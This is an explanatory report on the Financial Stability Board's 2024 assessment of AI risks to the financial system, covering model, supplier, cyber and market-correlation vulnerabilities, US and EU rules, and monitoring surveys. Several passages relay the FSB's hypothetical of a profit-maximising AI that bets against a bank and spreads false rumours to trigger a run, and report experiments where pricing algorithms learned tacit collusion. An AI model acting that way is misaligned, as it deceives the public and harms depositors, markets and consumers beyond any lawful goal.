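# The Financial Stability Board on whether existing financial rules cover the risks of AI

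## What the FSB concluded and recommended in November 2024

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body that coordinates the work of central banks, finance ministries and financial regulators. On 14 November 2024 it published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Banks, insurers and investment firms had used AI for years, for instance to detect fraud and score borrowers, and they were now experimenting with the kind of system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. The report examined whether this could make the financial system as a whole more fragile, and whether existing frameworks were enough to deal with it. These frameworks are the laws, rules, guidance and supervisory practice that already applied to financial firms, most of them not written for AI. The report concluded that they address many of the weak points, but that authorities may have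 more to do.

### What the FSB is, and why its reports bind nobody

The G20 governments set up the FSB in 2009, during the global financial crisis, to replace a weaker forum that the G7 had created ten years earlier. It brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions (FSB, 2024) and keeps in touch with about 70 more through regional groups. The United States, for example, sends the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank are also members, as are the international bodies that each set standards for one part of finance: the Basel Committee for banks, IOSCO for securities markets and the IAIS for insurance. Russia is still listed as a member, but its authorities have agreed to stay away from meetings for now.

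The FSB cannot order any of these members to do anything. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) requires members to decide by consensus and creates no legal rights or obligations. The articles of association that the FSB (2013) adopted the following January also let members recuse themselves at any time from a decision that does not fit their own laws or policies.

The FSB therefore relies on persuasion. Its members commit to implementing international standards and review one another's progress, and it reports regularly to the G20. Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, now chairs it. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction and cautioned the ministers about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. A finance ministry that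 ignores such a letter risks some embarrassment in front of its peers, but not a fine.

Most supervisors examine one firm at a time, on questions such as whether a bank holds enough capital or has tested the model it uses to approve loans. The FSB's charter instead gives it a "macroprudential" task, which means watching the financial system as a whole. Checks on individual firms can miss dangers that arise only from the firms' combined behavior. For example, a hundred banks might each use a well-tested model that satisfies their supervisors. If all hundred models lead the banks to sell the same bonds in response to bad news, the bond market could collapse even though no single bank did anything wrong.

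### From the 2017 report to the 2024 one

The FSB had already applied this reasoning to AI in its *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017). It wrote that if an important group of firms relied on the same data and algorithmic strategies, a shock could hit the group "as if it were a single node", even if the group consisted of thousands of legally independent companies.

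A team of experts from member authorities drafted that first report after two workshops with banks, technology companies and AI firms. They called it a "horizon-scanning piece" because hardly any data existed on who was using what. They worried mostly about future risks. A few large technology companies might become suppliers that every financial firm needed, and many of those suppliers might fall outside the regulatory perimeter, meaning that financial authorities would not supervise them. The experts also pointed out that firms were training many of their models in a period of calm markets, so nobody could be confident how the models would behave in a crisis. They urged a later update.

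The update came seven years later, in large part because of generative AI, which produces new text, images or computer code on request. It came to wide public attention with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The FSB thought two of its features mattered for finance. Staff could use it in ordinary language, without programming, so it could spread through a firm quickly. And the models cost so much to train that most financial firms would take a finished one from a technology company instead of building their own. The dependence on outside suppliers that the FSB had imagined in 2017 was starting to happen.

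In 2024, the FSB found that financial firms used AI mainly for internal operations and regulatory compliance. It did not find that AI had transformed the industry. Many firms preferred simpler models that their staff could interpret, as well as "co-pilot" tools that support human decisions without replacing them.

The FSB based its conclusions on its members' experience, existing research and meetings with industry. It also drew on *Regulatory approaches to Artificial Intelligence in finance* (2024), a survey of 49 jurisdictions by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The FSB cited this survey in the sentence that states its main judgement.

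The two organisations had also held a closed roundtable in Paris on 22 May 2024, under a rule against revealing who said what. According to the summary by the OECD and FSB (2024), participants thought that current regulations "sufficiently cover" the use of AI in banking and insurance, and that regulation was not holding back the benefits. They worried about regulatory arbitrage, where an activity moves to whichever sector has the laxest rules. This is modest evidence, because the session was designed to collect the industry's view, firms have an obvious interest in avoiding new rules, and the anonymity makes it impossible to tell a bank's opinion from a regulator's. The FSB did not adopt the phrase, and its own conclusion six months later was more cautious.

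### The four main vulnerabilities

The FSB uses "vulnerability" to mean a property of the financial system that can turn a shock into a wider disruption. For example, if two hundred banks depend on one data centre, a fire there is a shock and their shared dependence is the vulnerability. The FSB singled out four kinds of vulnerability that AI could make worse.

Third-party dependency is a firm's reliance on an outside supplier, and service provider concentration means that many firms rely on the same few suppliers. AI could increase both. Few financial firms can afford to train a large model, so most get their models, computing power and specialised chips from a few technology companies, some of which sell several of these together.

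Market correlation means firms acting alike at the same time. Firms that use the same models, or models trained on the same data, may make the same predictions and rush to sell the same assets, which would deepen a fall in prices.

Cyber vulnerability is exposure to attacks on computer systems. Generative AI could help criminals write malicious software and impersonate employees. Each AI system a firm installs also gives criminals something new to tamper with, such as its training data.

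The FSB grouped model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused, with data quality and governance, meaning how a firm approves and checks its models. AI could raise model risk because staff often cannot explain how a complex model reached its output, cannot inspect the data used to build a model bought from outside, and may not notice when a model gives a confident but false answer.

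The FSB presented nearly all of these risks as possibilities, for several reasons. Dependence on an AI supplier matters for the whole financial system only if the AI supports a critical service and the firm cannot easily switch suppliers. A service is critical if its failure could seriously impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal duties. The FSB did not know how often both conditions were met. It expected AI to have little effect on market correlation if firms use language models to draft documents and look things up, but possibly a large effect if they use them to design investment strategies. Some developments could also reduce the risks. Freely available models could make the big suppliers less dominant, and AI that tailors a strategy to each investor could make markets more diverse. Firms can also use AI to detect cyber attacks, although the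 FSB thought attackers might gain more in the short run because they do not have to be careful.

Beyond these four, the FSB named fraud, disinformation and misaligned AI systems. Criminals can use AI-generated voices and video to get past a bank's security checks, or submit fabricated insurance claims. In May 2023, a fake and probably AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon seems to have moved share prices briefly. The FSB feared that more convincing fakes could set off a bank run.

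The FSB calls an AI system misaligned if it does not work as intended or within legal, regulatory and ethical limits. Its hypothetical example is a system with the goal of maximising profit that bets against a bank's shares and then spreads false stories about the bank to start a run. The FSB had better evidence for a milder form of misalignment, from published experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high together without communicating with each other. It also listed some slower changes in competition, the wider economy and energy use, and admitted that nobody understood their effects well.

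### The central judgement

In its key sentence, the FSB wrote that "existing financial policy frameworks address many of the vulnerabilities" that come with financial firms' use of AI, but that "more work may be needed to ensure that these frameworks are sufficiently comprehensive". "Many of" is weaker than "largely" and leaves open how much remains uncovered and how serious those gaps are.

The FSB had two reasons to expect firms' existing duties to cover a good part of the risks from AI. First, the vulnerabilities are not unique to AI. Banks depended on outside suppliers, used faulty models and suffered cyber attacks long before they had chatbots, and AI mostly makes these problems more important. Second, financial firms must already deal with cyber and operational risks and manage the risks from their models and suppliers. A bank that replaces a spreadsheet with a neural network still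 has to validate the new model, and the FSB stated that using AI does not release a firm from such duties.

This argument is sensible as far as it goes, but the list of duties in its second premise leaves out market correlation. The risks it does list (cyber, operational, model and supplier) match the other three main vulnerabilities fairly well. It is hard to see how the list could include market correlation, since no firm can manage the risk that its competitors will all do the same thing it does. The FSB did mention market-wide tools that could help, such as the circuit breakers that exchanges use to halt trading when prices swing too far, but it added that authorities would also need better data and monitoring. It named no existing rule that would deal with disinformation or misaligned systems.

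The FSB did not specify which of the vulnerabilities existing frameworks cover. It largely left authorities to determine which rules address each one, and how well. It said that AI could raise issues beyond the scope of current regulation, and that some authorities had adopted or were considering AI-specific guidance. It also warned that future developments could bring new vulnerabilities.

### The three recommendations

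The FSB addressed its recommendations to national authorities, to the standard-setting bodies and to itself.

The FSB suggested that financial authorities consider ways to close the gaps in their data about AI. Some authorities had information about how the firms they supervise used AI, but the FSB described it as irregular snapshots of narrow groups of institutions. They knew even less about lightly regulated firms. An authority might learn that a bank uses AI in lending, for example, without learning whether the AI makes the decision or only helps with paperwork. The FSB proposed regular and one-off surveys, reporting by regulated firms, and use of firms' public disclosures. It also encouraged authorities to talk more with financial firms, academics, AI developers and other suppliers. Many of the developers are companies that no financial authority supervises.

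Next, the FSB recommended that authorities assess whether their regulatory and supervisory frameworks adequately address the vulnerabilities in the report, both at home and internationally. It specifically wanted a level playing field across sectors and between established firms and new entrants such as financial technology companies. If a bank has to test and document its lending model and a start-up offering the same loans does not, the lending and its risks may shift to the start-up. Participants had raised this arbitrage in Paris. Curiously, levelling the playing field is the only concrete step under this heading. The FSB proposed no method for judging adequacy and set no deadline.

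Finally, the FSB suggested that authorities consider strengthening their own ability to oversee AI. It cited a survey of 64 financial regulators, most of which reported lacking skills in data science and essential information technology. Supervisors can hardly challenge a bank's use of a model if they don't understand it. The FSB offered to help its members share information and good practice across borders and sectors, which might have to include authorities outside finance, such as privacy regulators. The FSB also suggested that supervisors make more use of SupTech, the technology they use in their own work. This includes AI, which can, for example, search large volumes of inspection documents.

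### "May wish to" or "calls for"?

In all three recommendations, the FSB wrote that authorities "may wish to" act, often only to "consider ways" of doing something. Its press release of the same day and the summary on its website used stronger words, saying that the report "calls for" authorities to improve their monitoring, assess their frameworks and build up their capabilities. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the FSB's secretariat, used stronger language still in its short summary, *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025). It wrote that the FSB "recommends" three actions, and it shortened "consider ways to address data and information gaps" to "close data gaps".

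The difference in wording between the report and the press release affects what authorities can fairly be held to, though press offices tend to choose strong verbs and too much should not be read into it. FSB members agree to let others monitor how they carry out "agreed commitments, standards and policy recommendations", in the words of the FSB's charter, but it is doubtful that "may wish to" gives a reviewer much to monitor. An authority that read the report, considered the surveys it suggests and decided against them would have done what the report suggested, but would have fallen short of the standard in the press release.

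The FSB acted on its own recommendations. *AI and Financial Stability* (Oezcan, 2025), a presentation by a member of the FSB's secretariat, describes a follow-up report from October 2025 on monitoring the adoption of AI. A year later, the FSB issued 12 sound practices for financial firms, according to *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026).

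## The case for and against relying on existing rules

The FSB named existing rules or tools for each of the four main vulnerabilities, but it left open how well they work. Defending its judgement requires answering that question, and for much of the list the defence is quite good.

The case for relying on existing rules rests on technology-neutral rules, which set duties or outcomes whatever technology a firm uses. Such rules stay relevant for longer as technology changes. If regulators had written detailed AI rules in 2017, they would have covered programs that score borrowers and detect fraud, but could easily have missed generative AI. A general duty to test any model used in lending would have covered both. A bank also cannot avoid the existing duties by renaming its software, and supervisors have long experience in applying them.

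### Which rules answer which vulnerabilities

Existing rules clearly address third-party dependency. Supervisors in many countries expect a bank to investigate a supplier before signing a contract, keep an inventory of its suppliers and reassess them periodically, and the FSB noted that these standards also apply to AI suppliers. As an example, it cited guidance issued in June 2023 by three American banking agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In November 2026 the web page announcing the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) still listed that guidance among the agency's most requested documents, which suggests that it is still in effect.

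Those standards address each bank's suppliers separately. The FSB's December 2023 toolkit also gives authorities ways to identify suppliers on which much of the financial system depends, but authorities are not required to use it.

The rules on model risk have changed since the FSB wrote in 2024. It could then cite SR 11-7, the American guidance of 2011, and SS1/23, a set of principles that Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published in 2023. Under such standards, supervisors expect a firm to validate a model, monitor it in use, compare its outputs with actual outcomes and check the quality of its data.

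On 17 April 2026 the American agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the same text to national banks, says generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) are "not within the scope of this guidance". The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and said that a bank's failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism".

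This weakens the case for relying on existing rules more than it may seem to. Generative AI was a large part of the reason for the 2024 report, and the FSB had assured readers that firms using AI would still be subject to model risk expectations. But the main US document setting out those expectations no longer covers generative AI.

Defenders can reply that excluding a tool from the guidance does not free banks to use it without controls. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, points to the next sentence of the same footnote, where the agencies wrote that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for tools outside the guidance. In November, the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order of that autumn. The OCC (2026) lists sixteen areas an examiner may look at, from testing to vendors,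 and suggests that the level of control could depend on what happens if the system fails. A simple program that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated one that only drafts memos. This approach is sensible, and technology-neutral in spirit. However, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, the framework creates no enforceable standards or supervisory expectations for banks.

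Existing rules probably fit cyber vulnerability best. The FSB could cite the Basel Committee's 2021 principles on operational risk, 2016 guidance for payment systems, clearing houses and similar infrastructure, and several other standards, none of which depends on who or what wrote the malicious code. A stolen password does the same damage whether a person or a chatbot wrote the phishing email. Many of the practices for AI-related cyber risk that the US Treasury collected from financial firms in 2024 came from existing standards. Some attacks are new, such as prompt injection, where an attacker manipulates a language model into revealing confidential information, but firms can add them to their existing tests. Speed is a harder problem, since AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

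Existing rules are a much weaker match for the risk of market correlation. The FSB named transparency requirements and circuit breakers, which IOSCO had studied in 2011 and 2018 in connection with automated trading and extreme volatility. These tools work on markets, but the FSB thought that correlation could also matter in lending and insurance pricing. A circuit breaker can do nothing if fifty banks all refuse loans to the same kind of business. Authorities have slower remedies for a credit squeeze, such as letting banks run down their capital buffers, and these work whatever caused the squeeze.

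### Who wants to keep the existing rules

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other market firms through three regional trade associations, made the fullest case for relying on existing rules in its July 2026 comments on the FSB's draft sound practices for firms. The GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to make clear that firms can rely on their existing frameworks for models, suppliers and cyber security wherever these achieve the intended result. It did not want "parallel AI-specific governance structures". It wrote that its members already face different definitions of AI in different places, and that rigid expectations about particular technologies would soon be obsolete. It also argued that a bank that spends its security budget on exotic AI scenarios may neglect basics such as controlling who has access to what.

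The GFMA's members would have to pay to comply with any new rules, so its preference for relying on existing ones is not surprising. The argument about priorities still deserves an answer.

American consumer banks took a similar position in October 2025, when the Consumer Bankers Association asked the White House science office for "tactical, common-sense enhancements" rather than an overhaul (CBA, 2025). The association also wrote that the principles in the model risk and third-party guidance should apply to banks' use of AI, and asked regulators to clarify how. Six months later, the agencies clarified the model risk guidance by excluding generative AI from it, which supporters of technology-neutral rules should not want.

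Some former officials share the industry's confidence. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), who used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely. However, Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

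The OECD's survey of 49 jurisdictions is the broadest source on how authorities approach AI in finance. But a survey of regulators is better evidence that existing rules apply to AI than that they work, because firms may not follow the rules that apply to them.

The authorities that the FSB consulted a year later sounded less certain. In the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), some said they were reviewing whether they needed to collect AI-specific data, building on their technology-neutral frameworks. Some also described a tension in keeping to a technology-neutral approach. These comments were about monitoring AI rather than writing rules, but it is difficult to judge whether neutral rules are working if nobody records which incidents involved AI.

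### An invented example: a bank buys a language model to help decide loans

Suppose an American bank with $50 billion in assets buys a language model from a technology company. The model reads applicants' accounts and business plans, then recommends whether to lend. A loan officer makes the decision.

Before buying, the bank should investigate the supplier under the 2023 third-party guidance. It can ask how the company tests its model, whose cloud it runs on and what happens if the service goes down, but it will learn only what the supplier is willing to disclose. The bank can refuse to buy, but if the two or three rival suppliers are equally secretive, it will have to do without the technology. The GFMA, whose members are some of the biggest financial firms in the world, admits that they may lack the bargaining power to get what they need into a contract.

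Someone then has to validate the model. The April guidance does not cover it because it is generative, though some model risk principles "may be instructive", according to the Morrison Foerster summary of the OCC's November framework. The bank might run the model on 10,000 old applications and check whether the borrowers it favours repaid. This is a decent test, but it has a serious flaw, because the bank does not know what data the developer used to train the model. If that data included news from the years after those loans, the model may "predict" that restaurants would struggle in 2020 because the news reported that they did. It would then perform very well on old loans but could be mediocre on new ones. The supplier may also update the model the month after the test, in which case the bank has validated a version it no longer uses.

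Once the model is in use, the bank's ordinary legal duties apply in full, including laws against discrimination in lending. These are the most binding duties in the example, since breaking them has consequences. The human check is weaker, because a loan officer who sees 200 recommendations a day, nearly all of them reasonable, will probably start to approve them without reading much. The GFMA itself writes that what matters is whether oversight works in practice, not whether a review step formally exists.

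Suppose the model fails in a downturn and starts to reject almost every builder and restaurant owner, including creditworthy ones. Under the OCC's framework, an examiner may look at whether the bank can detect the failure, suspend the model, return to manual decisions and remedy the harm to customers. A bank that does all this has coped well. But if forty other lenders bought the same model, builders across the country lose access to credit at the same time, even though each bank may have done everything its examiner could reasonably ask.

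### Where the rules run out

The last step of the example leads to the most serious objection to existing rules, which is that they apply to individual firms, while some of the danger comes from how firms interact. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) makes the academic case with a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how actors choose when the result depends on what others do. The paper finds that AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying existing weaknesses in the financial system, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of cash. This is partly because AI systems process common data at great speed, and partly because of strategic complementarities, where each actor has more reason to do something as others do it.

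To illustrate with an example not taken from the paper, suppose a fund holds bonds worth 100. If it sells now, it gets 90. If it waits, it will have 100 if the other funds also wait, but only 70 if they sell. Let *p* be the chance that the others sell. Waiting is worth 100 − 30*p* on average, so selling is better whenever *p* is above one third. Funds with different data and analysts will estimate *p* differently, and some will hold on to their bonds. If the funds' AI systems all read the same data, their estimates may all rise above one third within seconds. The funds would then all sell, although each would have been better off if they had all waited.

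No rule about good risk management prevents this, because a prudent fund that expects a crash should sell. The FSB noted that calibrating models to similar risk management standards can make firms' assessments of risk more alike, and that many firms using the "kill switches" on their automated systems at once could deepen a crisis. A supervisor could require similar standards and kill switches for good reasons and leave the system more fragile.

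Defenders of the existing rules reply that this is still theory. Such a model shows only that something can happen under its assumptions, and much depends on what firms use AI for. The GFMA adds that firms' own practices will provide a solid foundation for evaluating whether risks such as herding exist. That may be right, but evaluating a risk does not reduce it. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* mostly proposes action by the authorities rather than duties for firms. Danielsson and Uthemann want the authorities to build their own AI systems, connect them directly to the industry's, set up crisis facilities that work automatically and monitor how firms use AI.

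Existing rules also leave a gap around AI developers, many of which are outside the regulatory perimeter. A bank supervisor can question the bank in the example, but usually not the company that built its model. Defenders of existing rules answer that supervisors can reach developers indirectly, through the banks' contracts, and that some countries have gone further. Britain has a legal framework for overseeing "critical third parties", which the GFMA says could help in getting information from suppliers. But the GFMA also concedes that such frameworks often do not reach suppliers in other jurisdictions, and it wants authorities to treat dependence on a few AI companies as a systemic risk that individual firms cannot be expected to manage. Because the GFMA is the main lobby for existing frameworks, its position makes it hard to maintain that those frameworks cover concentration.

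The two sides agree on the facts about hidden training data. The GFMA acknowledges that most of the language models its members use come from a few suppliers that do not show customers their training or validation data. It wants supervisors to accept substitutes, such as alternative forms of testing and standardised documents in which a developer describes a model and its limits. This seems fair for everyday conditions, since banks have always judged employees by results without being able to inspect their reasoning. It is less convincing for crises, which are rare and so provide few results to judge by. The FSB also thought that serious model errors may be more likely during crises.

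*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), an earlier paper by Danielsson and Uthemann, also lists misalignment among the threats to stability. In the FSB's example, a system told only to maximise profit bets against a bank and spreads false rumours about it. According to the FSB, developers cannot easily specify in advance every objective that law and ethics require, and a system that optimises those they did specify may find a strategy they never imagined.

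There are two good replies. First, spreading lies to profit from a falling share price is already illegal in the major markets, and a firm cannot expect to escape liability by blaming its software. Second, ordinary access controls would stop this particular scheme by preventing the trading system from posting rumours online. The OCC's framework includes documenting what a system may access and do.

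But the law punishes manipulation afterwards, when the bank may already have failed, and the OCC's examiners do not visit hedge funds. The replies are even weaker for the pricing algorithms that learned in experiments to keep prices high without communicating. Competition law mostly forbids agreements between companies, and these algorithms made none, so existing law may fail to prohibit the harmful behaviour, rather than just being hard to enforce.

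### What European lawmakers decided

The European Union passed its AI Act, which applies across the economy, while this debate was still going on. The FSB cited the act as an example of new rules for problems that existing rules may not cover. EU lawmakers believed that existing legislation could not adequately deal with, for instance, the opacity of general-purpose models.

Two parts of the Act matter most for finance. The first classes AI as high-risk if it assesses individuals' creditworthiness or prices life and health insurance, and sets duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. The Act as passed in 2024 scheduled these duties for 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The second part has applied since August 2025 and covers developers of general-purpose models, who are usually beyond the reach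 of bank supervisors. It requires them to document their models for the companies that build on them and to publish a summary of their training data.

The obvious complaint is that the Act covers too much. The GFMA quotes the European Central Bank's request in March 2026 to exclude simple statistical methods such as linear regression from the high-risk category because anyone can see how they work. The request is reasonable and shows the risk of regulating a technology by name. A more basic limit is that the high-risk duties for lenders protect the applicant. They would help a builder whom the invented bank had wrongly refused, but would not stop forty banks from refusing builders at once.

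### Where the two sides really part

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to scrap the existing rules, and the GFMA concedes most of the gaps that critics point to, so the remaining disagreements are narrower.

One disagreement is about timing. The GFMA observes that methods for governing AI agents are still immature, and concludes that regulators should not write them into rules yet. The EU set duties before practice had settled, and the attorneys general want Congress to act while the federal agencies hold back. Both sides can be right, since early rules may lock in bad methods and late rules may arrive after a crisis.

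The other question is how much voluntary guidance can achieve. It may achieve a lot in most of the loan example, because a bank that lends on the advice of a bad model loses its own money and so has a strong reason to test the model. Guidance can't be expected to do as much about market correlation, because a fund that sells first in a panic protects itself and passes the losses to others, so it has no reason of its own to follow advice to hold on.

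## Whether authorities can see how AI is used in finance

Better data would settle much of this argument. The rules on suppliers matter most where an outside firm supports a critical service, so nobody can test whether they are enough without knowing which critical services run on AI. In the earlier example, forty lenders bought the same model. If thirty-eight use it to summarise applications and two let it recommend who gets a loan, examiners can probably deal with any problem bank by bank. If all forty let it recommend who gets a loan, one fault could cut off credit to a whole trade. A supervisor who knows only that forty banks share a supplier can't tell which situation they are in.

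In 2024, the FSB wrote that a lack of comprehensive data made it hard for the FSB to assess firms' uses of AI in depth. Its first recommendation was about closing such data gaps.

### Thirty per cent, or eighty-eight

One of the few adoption figures the FSB could cite came from a British survey. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets, asked firms about machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data. *Machine learning in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2022) reported that 72% of the firms that responded were adopting it. But the survey was voluntary, and 58% of the firms asked did not respond. The FSB noted this in a footnote and warned that the sample leaned towards larger firms.

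Suppose the authorities asked 100 firms and 42 answered, of which about 30 (72%) had adopted machine learning. The true share among all 100 firms could then be anywhere from about 30%, if none of the 58 that didn't answer had adopted it, to about 88%, if all of them had.

The 72% included firms that were not yet using machine learning. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that in 2022, 58% of respondents used it and another 14% planned to. Coincidentally, 58% of the firms surveyed did not respond, so the share of all surveyed firms using machine learning could have been anywhere from 24% to 82%. In the previous survey, in 2019, 67% of respondents used it and 63% of firms did not respond, which gives a range of 25% to 88%. The two surveys therefore can't prove that adoption rose, although the FSB's conversations with industry strongly suggested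 that it had.

Neither extreme is likely. A firm that does not use AI has little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it, so 72% was probably too high. The FSB also cited a US Census Bureau survey from June 2024, in which fewer than 7% of financial firms used AI. That survey covers the whole economy and counts only AI used to produce goods and services, so it is a poor guide to how large banks use AI in their back offices.

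### The British surveys since then

The later surveys are more useful, mainly because firms also rated how much each use of AI matters. In 2024, 118 firms answered and 75% of them were using AI. They rated 62% of their uses as low in materiality and only 16% as high, meaning important for business decisions, solvency or financial results. In a simple count of adopters, a bank that sorts its email with AI counts the same as an insurer that sets prices with it. The materiality ratings avoid this problem, though the firms were rating their own uses.

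The newest survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. Adoption among respondents had reached 86%, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). Participation was again voluntary, though the authorities encouraged all firms to respond, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. Britain has thousands of regulated financial firms, so the calculation above would now put adoption across all firms anywhere from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

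Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rate as highly material, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). The 2024 survey answers imply a figure of about a third, because suppliers then provided 33% of all AI uses and firms were as likely to rate a bought-in use highly material as any other use. The wording and the respondents may have changed, but such a large increase suggests that firms now depend on suppliers for important work. Only 24% of respondents said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* story.

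### What the FSB's members can see

South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, asked the FSB to report on how authorities can monitor the use of AI in finance. The FSB surveyed its members early that year and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It also interviewed authorities with experience of monitoring AI and met financial firms, academics and AI suppliers. It published the results in October.

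A large majority of respondents collected some data on AI adoption, usually by surveying firms. Over a third of those with supervisory powers had AI-related reporting in place. Fewer than half of all respondents collected data every year, and none collected it more often. This is slow for a technology that changes within months. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still had to use a 2024 adoption figure while the Bank and the FCA were gathering a new one.

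Some authorities used the OECD's definition of AI or the one in the EU's AI Act, others had written their own, and a few had none. Firms also disagree about whether to report a model they bought and then adapted as a third-party model or as their own. A country's dependence on suppliers could therefore appear to fall sharply just because a few large banks changed how they report these models.

### Direct and proxy indicators

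The most practical part of the monitoring report is its list of indicators. A direct indicator measures what an authority cares about, while a proxy measures something correlated with it.

For third-party dependency, an authority could count the critical AI services that depend on a single supplier, or the incidents firms report at AI suppliers. For cyber vulnerability, it could count AI-related attacks on financial firms, and cases where staff leak confidential data into an outside chatbot. For model risk, it could track how often examiners find faults in how firms govern their AI. It could also count fraud cases involving deepfakes, and customer complaints could give early warning of them.

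Several of these counts are reliable only if firms can tell when AI was used against them. A bank that loses money to a phishing email usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it, so a rise in reported "AI-related attacks" may just mean that firms have started looking for them.

Proxies are easier to obtain because many are already public. They include job advertisements, spending on technology, mentions of AI in company reports, and patents. But proxies can mislead. For example, the largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications over ten years, but AI's share of their applications stopped rising in the last three years, just as generative AI was spreading. The banks were probably still interested in AI but were buying models instead of inventing them, and patent data don't capture purchases.

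### Market correlation and the ChatGPT outages

The FSB could offer only proxies for market correlation. No direct measure is available yet. It would have to capture how firms' AI systems react to one another or how they behave in a stress test. Trading records aren't enough, because fifty funds that sell the same bond after a bad inflation report may have used the same model or may simply have read the same report. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing what the funds would have done without AI.

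A ChatGPT outage comes close to providing that comparison. Outages sometimes happen for reasons unrelated to share prices, so if trading changes during one, some investors were probably relying on ChatGPT. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) used this idea in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, a working paper the FSB cites as an early example of a potentially useful method. They found robust associations between outages and trading volume, the variability of returns and the bid-ask spread (the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell).

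Changes in trading volume during ChatGPT outages are decent evidence that people trade with its help, but much weaker evidence of herding. Volume would change even if investors were using ChatGPT to reach different conclusions. Authorities can also learn little from this method about models that funds run privately, because nobody announces their outages.

The other proxies are the number of firms that use each popular model or dataset, and the autonomy that firms give their models. The British figures on autonomy are fairly reassuring for now. In the 2026 survey, 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them much autonomy and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. 凤凰网 reported that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. Autonomy is a worse guide in lending, where human approval adds very little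 variety if loan officers all approve what the same model recommends.

The FSB wrote that there was still little empirical evidence of AI-driven correlation affecting markets. This is weak reassurance, because only a few of its members collected any data on the subject. Authorities have the most reason to check for market correlation, because existing rules fit it worse than the other main vulnerabilities, but it is also the one they know least about.

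The FSB offered no specific indicator for misaligned AI systems, explaining that practices for identifying them are not well developed. It suggested that authorities examine firms' model inventories, in particular the share of critical systems that are not calibrated to stay within legal, regulatory and ethical limits. This is close to circular, since a bank that knew which of its systems were misaligned would presumably have fixed them or switched them off. The category is also very wide. The FSB counts chatbots' confident false answers among the causes of misalignment, so a chatbot that misquotes a fee might be counted in the same statistic as a trading system that spreads rumours about a bank.

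### Following the supply chain

Authorities have made the most progress on third-party dependency, often because they were already monitoring suppliers. The FSB therefore chose this area for a case study of generative AI. It divided the supply chain into five layers: specialised chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models, and applications. Chips are the most concentrated layer, but many banks depend on chipmakers only through their cloud provider, so a list of a bank's own contracts won't show the dependence. The list may also omit pre-trained models, which banks often use without a formal contract.

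The FSB proposed looking at criticality, concentration and substitutability together to find the dependencies that could threaten the whole system. If 200 banks draft their emails with one company's chatbot, the market is concentrated but the service is not critical. An obscure AI supplier that handles one small bank's payments is critical to that bank, but its failure would barely affect anyone else. The danger to the system comes when many large banks need the same service for payments or lending and could not replace it for months.

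An authority can test criticality with a register of the AI services that firms could not do without. It can then count how many depend on the same supplier or on closely connected ones. To assess substitutability, the FSB suggested estimating the cost and time of switching, and using public rankings that compare models on price and performance. The rankings probably make switching look too easy, because a bank that finds an equally good model still has to negotiate a contract, connect the model to its systems and validate it.

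Authorities most often ask firms how many AI applications they use and how many of those come from outside the firm. A few ask which are critical, and they tend to rely on the firm's own assessment. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was examining substitutability in depth, and the surveys generally left out AI suppliers.

Even the better concentration figures need some care. In the 2024 British survey, the Bank of England and the FCA asked each firm to name its top three suppliers. The top three suppliers of models received 44% of mentions, up from 18% two years earlier. This measure counts a supplier that a bank uses for one small chatbot as much as the supplier behind all its fraud checks.

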